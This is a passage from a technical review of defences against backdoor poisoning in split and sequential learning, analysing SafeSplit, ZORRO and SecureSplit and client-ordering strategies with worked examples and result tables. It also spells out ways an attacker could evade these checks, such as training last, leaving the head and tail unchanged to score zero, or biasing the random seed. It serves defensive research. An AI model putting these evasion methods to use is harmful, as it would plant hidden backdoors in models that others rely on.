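Rieger and colleagues argue that learning new behaviour mostly changes the low frequencies, and that a backdoor is new behaviour that contradicts what the honest clients have taught the network. But the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so there is no obvious reason for neighbouring weights to change together. The main argument for this score is that it works well in experiments.

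The rotational score is meant to capture the direction of the change. In the conference paper, Rieger and colleagues define it through the angle between two successive backbones:

θₜ = arccos( Bₜ · Bₜ₋₁ / (‖Bₜ‖ · ‖Bₜ₋₁‖) )

ωₜ = (θₜ − θₜ₋₁) / Δt

Rₜ = ωₜ / 2π

A footnote in the later full version says that "arccos" was a mistake for "arctan". The full version also describes a different calculation. The server multiplies each weight by the mean of its row to get x, and by the mean of its column to get y. It then works out how much the angle of the point (x, y) changed during the turn and divides the change by 2π. The score is the sum of the differences between these results and those of other clients. Rieger and colleagues' conference slides describe the same steps, so the experiments probably used this calculation and not the printed formula.

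### Four clients, the last one malicious

Suppose honest clients A, B and C train in turn, followed by a malicious client M. For simplicity, let the low-frequency content of each update be a single number. With N = 4, three backbones pass the check on each score. The published algorithm computes a backbone's frequency score by summing its three smallest distances, including its distance of zero from itself, so the score equals the sum of its two smallest distances to other backbones.

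| Client | Low-frequency content | Distances to the other three | Frequency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.1, 0.2, 2.0 | 0.3 |
| B | 1.2 | 0.2, 0.3, 1.8 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.1, 0.3, 2.1 | 0.4 |
| M | 3.0 | 1.8, 2.0, 2.1 | 3.8 |

M's backbone has the highest frequency score, so it fails whatever its rotational score is. If its rotational score is also the highest, C's backbone is the newest to pass both tests. Client A then begins the next cycle from C's backbone, head and tail, as if M had never trained.

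The algorithm makes the same choice after the final turn, so if M trains last in the final cycle, the group releases C's checkpoint. No honest client trains after M, but the server still has a copy of the model from before M's turn, which a plain chain lacks.

The outcome is slightly worse if M's rotational score is low enough to pass. Exactly three of the four backbones pass on each score, so an honest one must then fail on rotation. If that is C, the server goes back to B, and C's honest turn is lost too.

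A rollback also complicates the formula for the update. When A trains from C's checkpoint, the previous backbone in the store is M's. Subtracting it would give A an update of −2.0 instead of 1.0, because the result would include the reversal of M's turn. The server therefore has to record which checkpoint each client started from and subtract that one.

### Whether the rotational score ignores scale

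Rieger and colleagues claim that the rotational score is robust to "variations in the scale of parameter updates", such as those caused by a different learning rate. This does not follow from the formula they printed.

The formula measures the angle between backbones, whereas the claim is about updates. Suppose a backbone has two weights, (10, 0), and a client's update is (0, 1). The angle between (10, 0) and the new backbone, (10, 1), is 5.7 degrees. If the client triples the update, the new backbone is (10, 3) and the angle grows to 16.7 degrees. The angle stays the same only when the whole backbone is scaled, as with (30, 0) and (30, 3), which are also 5.7 degrees apart.

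The corrected calculation has the same property. The weight multiplies both x and y, so it cancels out of the ratio y/x, leaving the column mean divided by the row mean. Suppose the row mean is 2 and an update raises the column mean from 1 to 1.5. For a positive weight, the angle goes from 26.6 to 36.9 degrees. An update three times as large raises the column mean to 2.5 and the angle to 51.3 degrees. Multiplying every weight in the backbone by the same positive number leaves the angles unchanged.

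Both scores therefore depend on the size of an update. This may help catch an attacker that changes the model a lot in one turn, but it also disadvantages honest clients that have more data and take more steps than the others.

### Results

In the standard experiment, two of ten clients were malicious. Rieger and colleagues gave each client a main class. For CIFAR-10, they drew 80 per cent of a client's images from all classes and 20 per cent only from its main class, which they call an IID rate of 0.8. One backdoor used a natural trigger, a striped background, and was meant to make the network classify cars in front of it as birds. The others used a coloured or white rectangle as the trigger.

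The values in the table are percentages. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing, CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in 100 classes, and the traffic signs come from the same collection Nuding used.

| Data and trigger | Backdoor accuracy, no defence | Backdoor accuracy, SafeSplit | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, SafeSplit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, striped background | 59.3 | 0.0 | 66.6 | 62.7 |
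| CIFAR-10, rectangle | 100.0 | 0.3 | 66.6 | 66.4 |
| MNIST, rectangle | 86.2 | 0.0 | 98.7 | 98.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, rectangle | 79.8 | 3.4 | 83.0 | 84.6 |
| CIFAR-100, rectangle | 93.3 | 0.1 | 76.8 | 76.5 |
| Traffic signs, rectangle | 30.0 | 0.6 | 58.0 | 63.7 |

The remaining 3.4 per cent on Fashion-MNIST may not come from a backdoor. An honestly trained model also sometimes produces the attacker's chosen output by mistake, partly because the rectangle hides some of the picture. In one example with an honestly trained CIFAR-10 model, this happened for 10.5 per cent of the triggered images. The traffic-sign result is the weakest evidence in the table, because the network's clean accuracy was only 58 per cent, far below that of Nuding's, and the attack succeeded less than a third of the time even without a defence.

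SafeSplit also kept backdoor accuracy at zero when the researchers varied the IID rate, which measures how alike the clients' data are. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 57.5 per cent with the defence and 59.5 without it at a rate of 0.6, and 68.1 with it and 69.4 without it at a rate of 1.0. SafeSplit reduced clean accuracy more on VGG11, an older network design, where it fell from 49.7 to 43.0 per cent under attack.

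The natural-trigger attack in the table poisoned three quarters of the malicious clients' images, but the attack was stronger when only half were poisoned. Without a defence, backdoor accuracy rose from 59.3 to 88.7 per cent and clean accuracy from 66.6 to 67.9 per cent. This agrees with Nuding's finding that an attacker does better by mixing in ordinary images. SafeSplit reduced backdoor accuracy to zero in this case too.

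The calculation with conflicting targets fits a different attack, in which the malicious clients tried to make the network swap two whole classes. Without a defence, the swap succeeded for only 22.7 per cent of the affected images on average, because the honest clients had many ordinary images of both classes and their training undid it. Their training did little to remove the backdoor for cars in front of stripes because they had hardly any such images. SafeSplit lowered the swap's success rate to 3.8 per cent, close to the 3.4 per cent error rate of a model trained without an attack.

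The algorithm visits the clients in the same order in every cycle, but Rieger and colleagues do not report the two attackers' positions in that order. Their results without the defence therefore cannot show how much an attacker gains by training last. With the defence on, position should matter less, because the server checks every turn.

Their experiments offer some evidence on a case that Nuding's left open, an attacker that joins only in the final cycle. When SafeSplit discards a malicious turn, the attacker's next turn starts from a model without the backdoor, much as a newcomer's would. Backdoor accuracy was near zero at the end of training, which suggests that the server can catch such a client. However, the gap between honest and malicious scores narrowed as the model's accuracy levelled off. The researchers recommend stopping training at that point, so a client that joins in the final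 cycle does so when the scores are hardest to tell apart.

Rieger and colleagues also tested attackers that knew the defence and tried to avoid standing out on one or both scores. In some tests, the attackers knew more about the backbone than a client normally would. Backdoor accuracy stayed at zero, but the tests cover only the evasions the designers thought of.

The server checks only the backbone, so it cannot detect changes a client makes to the head and tail. In one test, a backdoor confined to the client's own layers failed even without a defence. Such a backdoor might work if clients held more of the network's layers.

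Forwarding old heads and tails also weakens privacy, because a curious client receives the outer layers from before and after another client's turn and can compare them without colluding with another client. *ZORRO* (Sheybani, Rieger and colleagues, 2025) forwards fewer checkpoints and has the clients run the checks, partly because SafeSplit's comparisons burden the server.

### The honest majority and clients with unusual data

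SafeSplit assumes that at most N/2 − 1 clients are malicious, or four out of ten. Rieger and colleagues tested it up to this limit of 40 per cent, and backdoor accuracy stayed at zero. With five attackers among ten clients, the rule fails because six backbones pass on each score but only five are honest, so at least one malicious backbone passes each test no matter how odd it looks. The limit applies to clients, which Rieger and colleagues describe as mostly anonymous mobile devices, and one person may control several of them.

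The defense needs an honest majority, but it also needs the honest updates to resemble each other more than they resemble the attacker's. Suppose client C in the four-client example is an honest hospital with an unusual scanner, and the low-frequency content of its update is 6.0 instead of 0.9, with everything else unchanged. The frequency scores are then 2.2 for A, 2.0 for B, 7.8 for C and 3.8 for M. The attacker, M, now has one of the three lowest scores and passes, while C fails. If the rotational scores rank the clients the same way, the server discards C's turn and keeps M's.

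Such a mistake can be permanent. Later honest clients train on the poisoned model, and their updates look normal because they do not add the backdoor. After N more turns, the store no longer contains a checkpoint from before the attack.

Honest clients lose turns even when nobody attacks. The rule ranks the backbones instead of comparing their scores with a fixed threshold, so with ten clients, four backbones always fail on each score. If two of the ten clients are malicious, at least two of the four failing backbones come from honest clients. Rieger and colleagues write that honest clients exceed the limit only occasionally. An honest client's failure does no harm if a newer backbone passes, but if the newest backbone fails, its client loses that turn. In a test without attackers, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 50 cycles was 66.6 per cent with SafeSplit and 69.3 per cent without it.

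Some clients may lose much more than this average of 2.7 points. SafeSplit never bans a client, so a client that fails in one cycle can try again in the next. But a hospital with unusual scans has the same scans in every cycle, so it may fail every time, and the model would then learn nothing from those scans.

The experiments hardly test this case, because every client's data were unusual to the same degree. Nuding's experiment, in which only one client had certain sign classes, would be a better test, because a server that kept discarding that client's turns would lose those classes. Researchers would have to report accuracy on each client's own data, as well as the average, to detect this loss.

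### A less favourable test of SafeSplit

SafeSplit did much worse in an independent comparison. *SecureSplit* (Dou, Cui and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence for a different form of split learning, in which the clients train in parallel and hold different information about the same people. For example, one company might know their incomes and another their repayments. Shabbir and colleagues call this vertical partitioning, as opposed to horizontal partitioning, where each client has the same kind of data about different people.

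SecureSplit filters the data that clients send to the server and leaves the checkpoints alone. It first compresses the numbers that represent each example to two, using a method that keeps similar examples close together, and then expands them again in a way that magnifies small differences. The server finds the median of all the examples and the radius R around it that contains half of them. It then enlarges the radius to

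(1 + 1/(α + σ)) · R

where σ is the variance of the examples and α is a setting, normally 1.5. The server discards everything outside this radius. When the examples lie close together, the radius grows by up to two thirds. When they are widely scattered, which may be a sign of an attack, it hardly grows at all.

For the comparison, Dou and colleagues moved this filter to U-shaped split learning and placed it between the head and the backbone. They again used ten clients, two of them malicious, and the attack from the SafeSplit paper. The table shows backdoor accuracy in per cent, with clean accuracy in brackets. ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and CINIC-10 is a larger dataset related to CIFAR-10.

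| Data | No defence | SafeSplit | SecureSplit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94 (67) | 32 (66) | 4 (68) |
| ImageNette | 72 (62) | 15 (60) | 6 (64) |
| MNIST | 92 (95) | 23 (97) | 5 (98) |
| CINIC-10 | 87 (65) | 27 (60) | 8 (67) |

SafeSplit still prevented most of the attack's success, but the attack's 32 per cent success rate on CIFAR-10 is far higher than the 0.0 and 0.3 per cent that SafeSplit's designers measured. VFLIP, an older defence built for vertically partitioned data, did better than SafeSplit on MNIST and CINIC-10.

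The paper does not explain the gap. The rotation formula may be responsible, since anyone who implemented SafeSplit from the conference paper would have used the version that its designers later corrected. Another possible cause is timing. Dou and colleagues started the poisoning in round 80 of 120 in their main experiments. If they did so here too, the attack began when honest and malicious scores were already close together.

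It is also unclear why SecureSplit succeeded in a chain, because its filter relies on most of the examples being clean. In the main experiments, only 1 per cent were poisoned. In a chain, the server receives data from one client at a time, so most of the examples may be poisoned during a malicious client's turn. A poisoned example can also be an ordinary photograph, such as a car in front of a striped background, with a false label. The label stays with the client and affects the server only through the gradients, which the filter does not examine. Each team found its own method to be the best, so a fair ranking would need a third group to run both, with the corrected formula and with attackers at known places in the order.

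## Split learning: making each client prove that its update was checked

SafeSplit's server can inspect only the backbone, because the clients keep the head and tail. A client could check its own head and tail before passing them on, but a malicious one would falsely report that they were fine. In ZORRO, Sheybani and colleagues have every client run the check and attach a cryptographic proof that it did so correctly.

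### A proof that keeps its inputs secret

Someone who draws a card from an ordinary pack can prove that it is red without showing it. She turns over 26 black cards from the 51 that remain. If her card were black, the rest of the pack would contain only 25 black cards, so her card must be red. Nobody learns whether it is a heart or a diamond.

This is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The statement can be that a certain program, run on a certain input, gave a certain result (*Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing*, 2026). The prover writes the program as a circuit, a fixed network of simple operations such as additions and multiplications, and the verifier checks the proof without seeing the private inputs. In a sound system, a prover has only a negligible chance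 of getting a false statement accepted.

A malicious client might still run the check on a harmless model and pass on a poisoned one. To prevent this, each client gives the server a hash of its head and tail. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any weight changes, and the proof covers only weights that match it.

Sheybani and colleagues present ZORRO as the first use of zero-knowledge proofs to secure split learning, but *Mathematical Proposal for Securing Split Learning Using Homomorphic Encryption and Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) had already suggested using them for this purpose.

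### One turn under ZORRO

The clients pass along a queue of three checkpoints, the update that produced each one, and a pointer to the checkpoint from which the next client should train. A turn runs as follows:

1. The client compares the checkpoints with the hashes on the server and verifies its predecessor's proof.
2. It trains from the checkpoint that the pointer names, while the server runs the matching backbone.
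3. It adds its new checkpoint to the queue and scores all four updates.
4. It drops the checkpoint with the highest score and points to the one with the lowest.
5. It proves to the server and the next client that it carried out steps 3 and 4 correctly.
6. If they accept the proof, it hands over the queue and the pointer.

The server helps verify the proof because a malicious successor could reject a valid one. The proof hides the weights from the server but not from the successor, which receives the checkpoints themselves, as in SafeSplit.

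The score measures how much an update changed the low frequencies of the head and tail. The client arranges their weights in a square, applies the discrete cosine transform to the update U, and adds up the absolute values of the low-frequency results:

s = Σ |DCT_low(U)|

Two adjustments favour recent work. The client multiplies the newest score by a number β, normally 0.7, and divides the oldest by it. In this invented example, the last two rows are alternatives:

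| Checkpoint | Score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| Oldest in the queue | 10 | 14.3 |
| Second | 11 | 11 |
| Third | 9 | 9 |
| New, from an honest client | 12 | 8.4 |
| New, from an attacker | 30 | 21 |

After the honest turn, the oldest checkpoint is discarded and the next client continues from the new one. After the malicious turn, the attacker's checkpoint is discarded because it has the highest score, and the next client starts from the third checkpoint.

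Proving the cosine transform directly would be slow. The transform of a square matrix U can be written as C · U · Cᵀ, where C is a fixed matrix of cosines. The client computes the result D outside the proof and commits to it with a hash. The verifier then picks a random vector r, and the client proves only that

D · r = C · (U · (Cᵀ · r))

A wrong D is very unlikely to pass if r is drawn from a large enough range, or if the verifier repeats the test. For a million weights, the two full matrix products take about two billion multiplications, while the test takes about four million. In practice, Sheybani and colleagues found the test about 100 times faster than computing the transform inside the proof.

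### The attacker's dilemma

A malicious client can lie about the check, for example by reporting a low score for its own update. Its proof then fails, and the server can trace the failure to that client and exclude it. If the client instead runs the check honestly, it loses its checkpoint because of the high score. Exclusion is a weaker threat when clients are anonymous devices, since the attacker may be able to rejoin with another device.

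The dilemma also depends on the poisoned update scoring high. In the example, if the attacker's checkpoint scores below about 12.9, it becomes the starting point for the next client. If it scores between 12.9 and 20.4, it stays in the queue but the pointer goes to another checkpoint. In both cases, the attacker can truthfully prove that it ran the check.

### What the proof leaves open

The proof shows that the client scored the committed weights correctly and updated the queue accordingly, but it does not cover the client's data. Khan and Michalas (2025) point out in *Oops!... They Stole it Again* that a client in U-shaped split learning holds both the images and the labels, so it can easily relabel a training image as the class it wants.

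Also requiring clients to prove that they trained correctly would not close this gap. In *ZKSL* (Zheng, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which is designed for vertically partitioned data, each party commits to its data and proves that it computed every training step correctly from them. *ZKSL* assumes that an outside process has already established that the data are genuine. Nuding's basic attacker, which trains normally on falsely labelled images, could still provide a valid proof.

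In *Verifiable Split Learning via zk-SNARKs*, Alaa, González Ferreiro and colleagues (2025) use a circuit that proves only that the new values equal the old ones plus an update, which is also true of a poisoned update. They suggest giving honest participants a set of validated samples to protect against poisoned data, but their experiments measure only running time.

ZORRO's scoring rule also appears to have a loophole. It examines only the head and tail, which hold about 0.1 per cent of the weights in ResNet-18, and the proof does not show that they came from the same training as the backbone. A malicious client could send poisoned gradients to change the backbone, then submit the head and tail unchanged. Its update to those parts and its score would both be zero, so the pointer would go to its checkpoint. The score would stay zero when multiplied or divided by 0.7, so later clients would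 keep returning to this checkpoint unless another update also scored zero.

Sheybani and colleagues do not report testing this attack, and only an experiment could show whether a backdoor takes hold while the outer layers stay fixed. The attack would also stop the model from improving, which the group might notice. The researchers say ZORRO can be combined with a server-side defence, which could inspect the backbone.

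Finally, the circuit has to be right, because soundness means only that its conditions hold, and its designers may have written the wrong ones. *Natural-Language Zero-Knowledge Verification via Skeptical MCP Tools* (2026) cites a study of 141 real vulnerabilities in systems that use one common type of proof. According to *SoK* (2026), a study of security tools for zero-knowledge proofs, automated tools find some errors in circuits but do worse on whole projects than on small pieces of code.

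In the ZORRO paper, the detection algorithm scores updates, but the outline of the circuit scores the models themselves. The outline may be shorthand, but anyone who implemented it literally would prove that the wrong calculation was done.

### Results

The standard experiment used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, two of them malicious. The attackers poisoned three quarters of their images. Training began from a model already trained for three honest rounds, and the results are averages of three runs. For CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which has small photographs in 200 classes, the researchers used 100 clients and a larger network. Forest Cover Type is a table of measurements from a national forest. The values are percentages.

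| Data | Backdoor accuracy, no defence | Backdoor accuracy, ZORRO | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, ZORRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.3 | 4.5 | 70.6 | 73.0 |
| MNIST | 100.0 | 37.0 | 67.7 | 99.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100.0 | 1.4 | 84.7 | 86.2 |
| Forest Cover Type | 87.4 | 0.0 | 45.4 | 99.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100.0 | 0.3 | 47.0 | 55.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 100.0 | 0.1 | 58.5 | 66.9 |

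The MNIST figure conflicts with the paper's summary, which puts backdoor accuracy below 6 per cent. The figure comes mainly from one of the three runs, although ZORRO removed every poisoned checkpoint in all of them. Sheybani and colleagues suspected that the trigger, a white rectangle in a corner that is otherwise always black, causes errors even in models without a backdoor. They trained three models without any attacker, and each model gave every triggered digit the same label, though the label differed between models. If that label matches the attacker's target label, the measured backdoor accuracy is 100 per cent even though the model has no backdoor.

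ZORRO also cut backdoor accuracy in five other networks on CIFAR-10, from more than 98 per cent to between 2.2 and 5.6 per cent. Backdoor accuracy stayed low with up to 1,000 clients. When only 40 per cent of each client's data came from the common distribution, ZORRO lowered backdoor accuracy from 58.4 to 2.8 per cent and raised clean accuracy from 17.9 to 36.2 per cent.

Attackers did little better when they tried to disguise their updates by adjusting the frequencies, changing the learning rate or poisoning fewer images. The most successful attack clipped its updates and added noise. It reached 6.2 per cent, above the 4 per cent that the researchers give as the limit for all these attacks.

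All these measurements come from ZORRO's designers. Backdoor defences published in 2026, such as SecureSplit and *ProtoGuard-SL*, are designed for vertically partitioned data, so they are not direct successors to ZORRO.

### The cost of proving

For a head and tail with a million weights, the proof adds less than 10 seconds to a turn. The client and the verifiers exchange less than 200 megabytes even with ten million weights. ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 needs far less, since its head and tail have only 14,666 weights.

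However, Sheybani and colleagues timed the proofs on a server with a terabyte of memory, using up to 100 parallel threads. The proofs would take longer on the weak devices that split learning is meant for. Memory is less of a problem, since the largest model they measured needed 943 megabytes for the defence, compared with about 860 for ordinary training of the same type of network on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer.

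ZORRO is fast because it proves a check on a few weights once per turn, whereas Zheng and colleagues prove every training step. For LeNet, a small network for reading digits, their proof for two images took 11.9 seconds on a 32-core machine. At that rate, one pass through MNIST's 60,000 training images would take about four days. Each proof for VGG11, a larger network, took 214 seconds. With graphics cards and proofs running in the background during training, a LeNet training round took about 1.3 seconds.

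### Whether the share of attackers matters

Sheybani and colleagues say that ZORRO needs no assumption about the share of malicious clients. Unlike SafeSplit, which needs an honest majority, ZORRO scores each update by its own size, so submitting many similar poisoned updates does not improve the score of any of them.

The security argument also requires that the server not cooperate with the attackers and that the queue contain at least one clean checkpoint at the start. Every turn adds one checkpoint and removes one. If the check always removes a newly added poisoned checkpoint, the clean one survives any number of malicious turns.

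To get a clean starting model without a pretrained one, all the clients first train separately from the same random weights, and the last client uses the check to choose among the results. This method chose an honest client's model in every test, even when malicious clients trained first. It requires at least one honest client, and if there are very few, the model learns from very little honest data. Clean accuracy fell as the share of attackers rose.

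The check does not always remove a poisoned checkpoint from the queue. In a standard run on CIFAR-10, it did so 94.7 per cent of the time when the queue contained one. For VGG11 and MicronNet, a small network for traffic signs, the figure was only 55.5 per cent. Backdoor accuracy still stayed low because a poisoned checkpoint can remain in the queue without the pointer moving to it. But three malicious clients in a row could replace all three clean checkpoints if the check missed each of them.

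The results are also sensitive to the settings. With β at 0.5, backdoor accuracy rose to 34.9 per cent. With β at 1.0, it fell to zero, but the loss of honest clients' work left clean accuracy at only 23.6 per cent. A queue of one checkpoint let backdoor accuracy rise to 35.4 per cent, while a queue of 40 reduced clean accuracy to 59.0 per cent. A group has to choose these values before it knows what an attacker will do.

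ZORRO, like SafeSplit, may disadvantage an honest hospital with unusual scans. If its scans require large changes to the head and tail, its score will be high, so it will drop its own work, and the proof will correctly show that it did.

### The final turn

No honest client trains after the last turn, but the server can still verify the last client's proof. If the group releases the checkpoint that the pointer refers to, a final turn with a high score does no damage.

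Sheybani and colleagues do not describe this release step. The server has the backbones but not the heads and tails, so the group must get those from a client and compare them with the stored hashes. If the last client fails its proof or refuses to hand over the heads and tails, the client before it can supply the earlier queue, provided it kept a copy.

A malicious client whose poisoned update passes the check still benefits from training last. Sheybani and colleagues argue that their defence, ZORRO, removes large manipulations, and that sequential training helps because honest clients overwrite small ones. After the final turn, no client is left to overwrite them. An attacker that leaves the head and tail unchanged would also be harder to notice, because the group has no later turns in which to see the model fail to improve.

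The experiments placed attackers at random or at the start, never deliberately at the end. With two attackers among ten clients, a random order puts an attacker last a fifth of the time. If the researchers drew new random positions for each of an experiment's three runs, there is about an even chance that none of them had an attacker last.

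## Whether the order of clients can serve as a defence

SafeSplit and ZORRO both score updates to find the poisoned ones, and an honest hospital with unusual scans can fail the check. A group can also protect itself without a detector by deciding who trains last, when training stops and which model to release, or by giving up sequential training.

### Trusted clients at the end

Nuding suggested putting trusted clients at the end of the cycle and stopping once accuracy settles, but left this for future work. Later tests of the idea are hard to find. The closest evidence is from Nuding's runs in which the attacker trained first, because four honest clients trained after it in every cycle. Stopping between cycles 20 and 45 would have given a fairly accurate model with a backdoor that was not yet reliable. After 100 cycles, having honest clients train last no longer made a difference.

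The group would have given up some accuracy for this protection, since the model was still improving at cycle 20. If it had waited for accuracy to level off, it might well have trained for too long. The rule works only when the network learns the ordinary task well before it learns the trigger.

In the two-weight calculation, if the attacker trains first and the honest clients last, the trigger response after n cycles is 1 − (cos²θ)ⁿ, where θ is the angle between ordinary and triggered inputs. After five cycles, this response is 0.999 at 60 degrees but 0.14 at 10 degrees. Stopping early therefore helps most against triggers that barely change the input.

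A competent attacker would probably leave the group less time than Nuding's attacker did. Nuding's attacker poisoned all its images, which Rieger and colleagues found to be the weakest choice. In their split-learning tests without a defence, backdoor accuracy was 24.0 per cent when the malicious clients poisoned all their images, 88.7 per cent when they poisoned half and 85.3 per cent when they poisoned a quarter. Rieger and colleagues suspect that images with a single label cause changes that honest clients can easily reverse.

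Long training gives early backdoors time to become established. Shabbir and colleagues point out that split learning never resets the model, so later honest clients unknowingly continue training an altered one. Parallel averaging has a similar problem. If a defence misses a little of the attack in each round, the backdoor eventually gets in. Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022) call this backdoor leakage in *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*. They use early stopping too, but combine it with a filter that removes suspicious clients.

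Reserving the last place for trusted clients also has drawbacks. The model is biased towards their data, and the released version exposes the last client's records most. An attacker who hacks that client gets the best position for an attack in every cycle.

### A random order

If nobody is trustworthy enough to go last, the group can draw lots. With 2 attackers among 10 clients, the last turn is malicious with probability 2/10, or 20 per cent. The chance that at least one of the last two turns is malicious is

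1 − (8/10) · (7/9) ≈ 38 per cent.

For the last three turns it is 53 per cent. These figures matter because a single honest turn may not remove a backdoor.

A random draw stops the attacker from choosing its place, but the attacker can still be drawn last. The risk grows if one person can register several clients. If the attacker in this example adds three more, it controls 5 of 13, and the chance that a malicious client trains last rises from 20 to 38 per cent.

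The attacker must have no influence over whoever draws the client order. A malicious client that runs the random number generator can keep changing the seed (the starting number) until it gets an order that suits it. With two attackers among ten clients, it needs five tries on average to put one of them last.

*Basil* (Elkordy, Prakash and Avestimehr, 2021) describes sequential training in a ring without a server. The clients sort their identity numbers and shuffle them with a generator whose seed could be, for example, the number of clients. All of them get the same order, but because the seed is known in advance, anyone who knows the identity numbers can work out the order before training begins. An attacker that could pick its own number, or change the number of clients, could influence the order.

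Each client could instead choose a secret number and publish a hash of it. Once all the hashes are public, the clients reveal their numbers and use the sum as the seed. Nobody can then pick a number after seeing the others. A client that foresees an unfavourable result can still refuse to reveal its number, so the group needs a rule for that case, such as excluding the client.

The order should also stay hidden until it is needed. A client that knows it will train last can behave honestly in every earlier turn and attack only when nobody trains afterwards. If it does not know, it has to either attack more often, which gives the others more chances to notice, or attack once and risk that others train after it. An independent coordinator can hide the order by naming the next client only at the hand-over.

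Even then, a client that knows how many turns are planned may work out that its turn is last. The group can avoid this by saving the checkpoints from the final cycle and, after training ends, picking one at random to release. In the example, the chosen checkpoint still comes directly from a malicious turn 20 per cent of the time, but no client can know beforehand which turn's checkpoint will be released.

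Elkordy and colleagues use the random order for another purpose, which is to spread attackers around the ring. Each client receives the latest models from its S predecessors and continues from the one with the lowest loss on its own data. This fails if S malicious clients sit in a row. For b attackers among N clients, the probability of that is at most

b! (N − S)! / ((b − S)! (N − 1)!)

With 33 attackers among 100 clients, this is about 0.05 per cent for S = 10 and 0.00004 per cent for S = 15, but the chance that the last client is malicious is still 33 per cent. A backdoored model that handles ordinary inputs well can also have the lowest loss, and honest clients would then choose it.

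Training clients in a random order may make training less steady when their data differ. *Data Heterogeneity and Forgotten Labels in Split Federated Learning* (2025) compares single runs of a form of split learning, in which accuracy on individual classes fluctuated more with a random order than with a fixed cyclic one.

### Honest training after the last cycle

The group can also add a final phase in which only trusted clients train or the group trains the model on data it has checked. This phase can last much longer than an ordinary turn and does not require changing the order of clients in earlier cycles.

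Nuding's mid-cycle tests, run after four honest turns, give an idea of what a short final phase of honest training can do. Those turns often weakened the backdoor considerably in the first half of training but had little effect later.

Longer training by honest clients should work better, but it isn't guaranteed to. Fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) removes many backdoors, but *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors* (Pham, Ta and colleagues, 2024) showed that some survive it.

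This measure may work best against a client that joins only in the final cycle, since its backdoor has had only one turn to take hold, but nobody appears to have tested this. The data for the final phase also need to represent all the clients, or the model will forget what it learned from those left out.

### A clean test set before release

Testing the model on ordinary inputs takes little effort and is worth doing. It would have revealed Nuding's attacker during much of the training, and a group that had kept an earlier checkpoint could have released that one instead.

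Small drops in accuracy are harder to detect. When a model is right 95 per cent of the time, a test on 1,000 images has a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. A hospital group with a few hundred test scans could miss a considerably larger drop.

The test cannot detect a trigger that it does not include. Sheybani and colleagues note that there are too many possible triggers and target labels for a defender to guess the right ones. A three-by-three-pixel square fits into a 32-by-32 image in 900 places, which makes 9,000 patterns if the square can be any of ten colours. These do not include other kinds of trigger, such as a striped background or a pair of glasses.

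Choosing between models by their loss has the same weakness. *FedSharp* (Sinha, Farajzadeh et al., 2026) describes an attack that changes one weight by a large amount. This hardly affects the loss, so the altered model often ranks among the best.

### Limiting change and averaging checkpoints

The last client has less influence if one turn can change the released model only a little. The group can limit that change by capping the update per turn or by releasing the average of several recent checkpoints. The one-weight calculation shows the trade-off. As before, each client closes half of the gap to its target, the ordinary target is 0, and one client in five has a target of 10. The table shows the released value of w after one pass.

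| Client with the target of 10 | No measure | Change capped at 1 per turn | Average of all five checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker, last | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Honest hospital with unusual data, last | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Attacker, first | 0.31 | 0.06 | 1.94 |

Both measures cut the late attacker's effect to a fifth, but they cut the honest hospital's effect by the same factor. Pooled training would give the hospital an effect of 2, so it now has half the influence its share of the data would justify. Averaging also makes the early attack six times as effective, because it includes checkpoints from before the honest clients had repaired the damage.

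A cap reduces the early attack if it applies from the start, but it slows the repair if the group introduces it later. If w is already 5 when the cap takes effect, four honest turns bring it down only to 1, instead of 0.31 without the cap.

An attacker can also stay within the cap and build up a backdoor over many turns. In the two-weight calculation at 60 degrees, if the attacker may add at most 0.1 times v per turn, a single turn at the end gives a trigger response of 0.1. If the attacker instead trains first in every cycle, the honest clients remove a quarter of each addition, so the response grows by 0.075 per cycle and reaches 0.9 after 12 cycles. The cap therefore works better against an attacker that joins late than against one that takes part regularly.

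The consolidation penalty of Song and colleagues involves a similar conflict between stability and learning. It could even help an attacker, though Song and colleagues did not test this. Each client reports which weights are important, so a malicious client could exaggerate the importance of the weights that carry its backdoor, and the penalty would then discourage later clients from changing them.

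Direct tests of such limits against backdoors are discouraging. Differential privacy, which includes a limit on updates, failed in Rieger and colleagues' split-learning comparison and was the only defence they compared that clearly reduced clean accuracy.

A person or server other than the client has to enforce a cap on training, because a malicious client will ignore it. The enforcer needs the model from before and after each client's turn, which makes it easier to infer what is in that client's data.

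Sinha and colleagues tested averaging recent models in a ring of 100 clients, 33 of them malicious and placed at random. Each client keeps the latest models from its 66 predecessors and discards any with a suspiciously large change in a single weight. It then averages the 33 models with the lowest loss and trains from that average, with a penalty for moving far from it. The connections between clients added random noise to the models.

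On handwritten digits, this method reached 93.5 to 94.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 29.4 to 38.1 per cent for Basil, which continues from a single model. Much of the difference comes from the noise rather than the attackers, since Basil's accuracy fell similarly when every client was honest.

The attackers either sent random weights or altered one weight, so the results cover lost accuracy but not backdoors. Those that altered one weight behaved honestly for the first 20 of 500 cycles, but none waited until the end to attack. If many backdoored models had low losses, they could make up most of the average.

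### Switching to parallel averaging

Parallel averaging has no last client within a round, and the server can use a robust average. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025), a theory of backdoors in federated learning, explains that robust averages limit the effect of any single update.

Timing still matters between rounds. In the one-weight calculation with five clients, an attacker that joins only the final round moves w from 0 to 1. If four honest rounds follow the attack, w falls back to 0.06. The late attack has 16 times the effect of the early one. The ratio is the same in a chain, but there both effects are five times as large.

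*Fractional-Order Federated Learning* (2026) points out that a client can forge its update, so with a plain average, even the limit of one fifth applies only to attackers that train normally. A robust average prevents extreme forgeries, but an attacker can stay within the range it allows.

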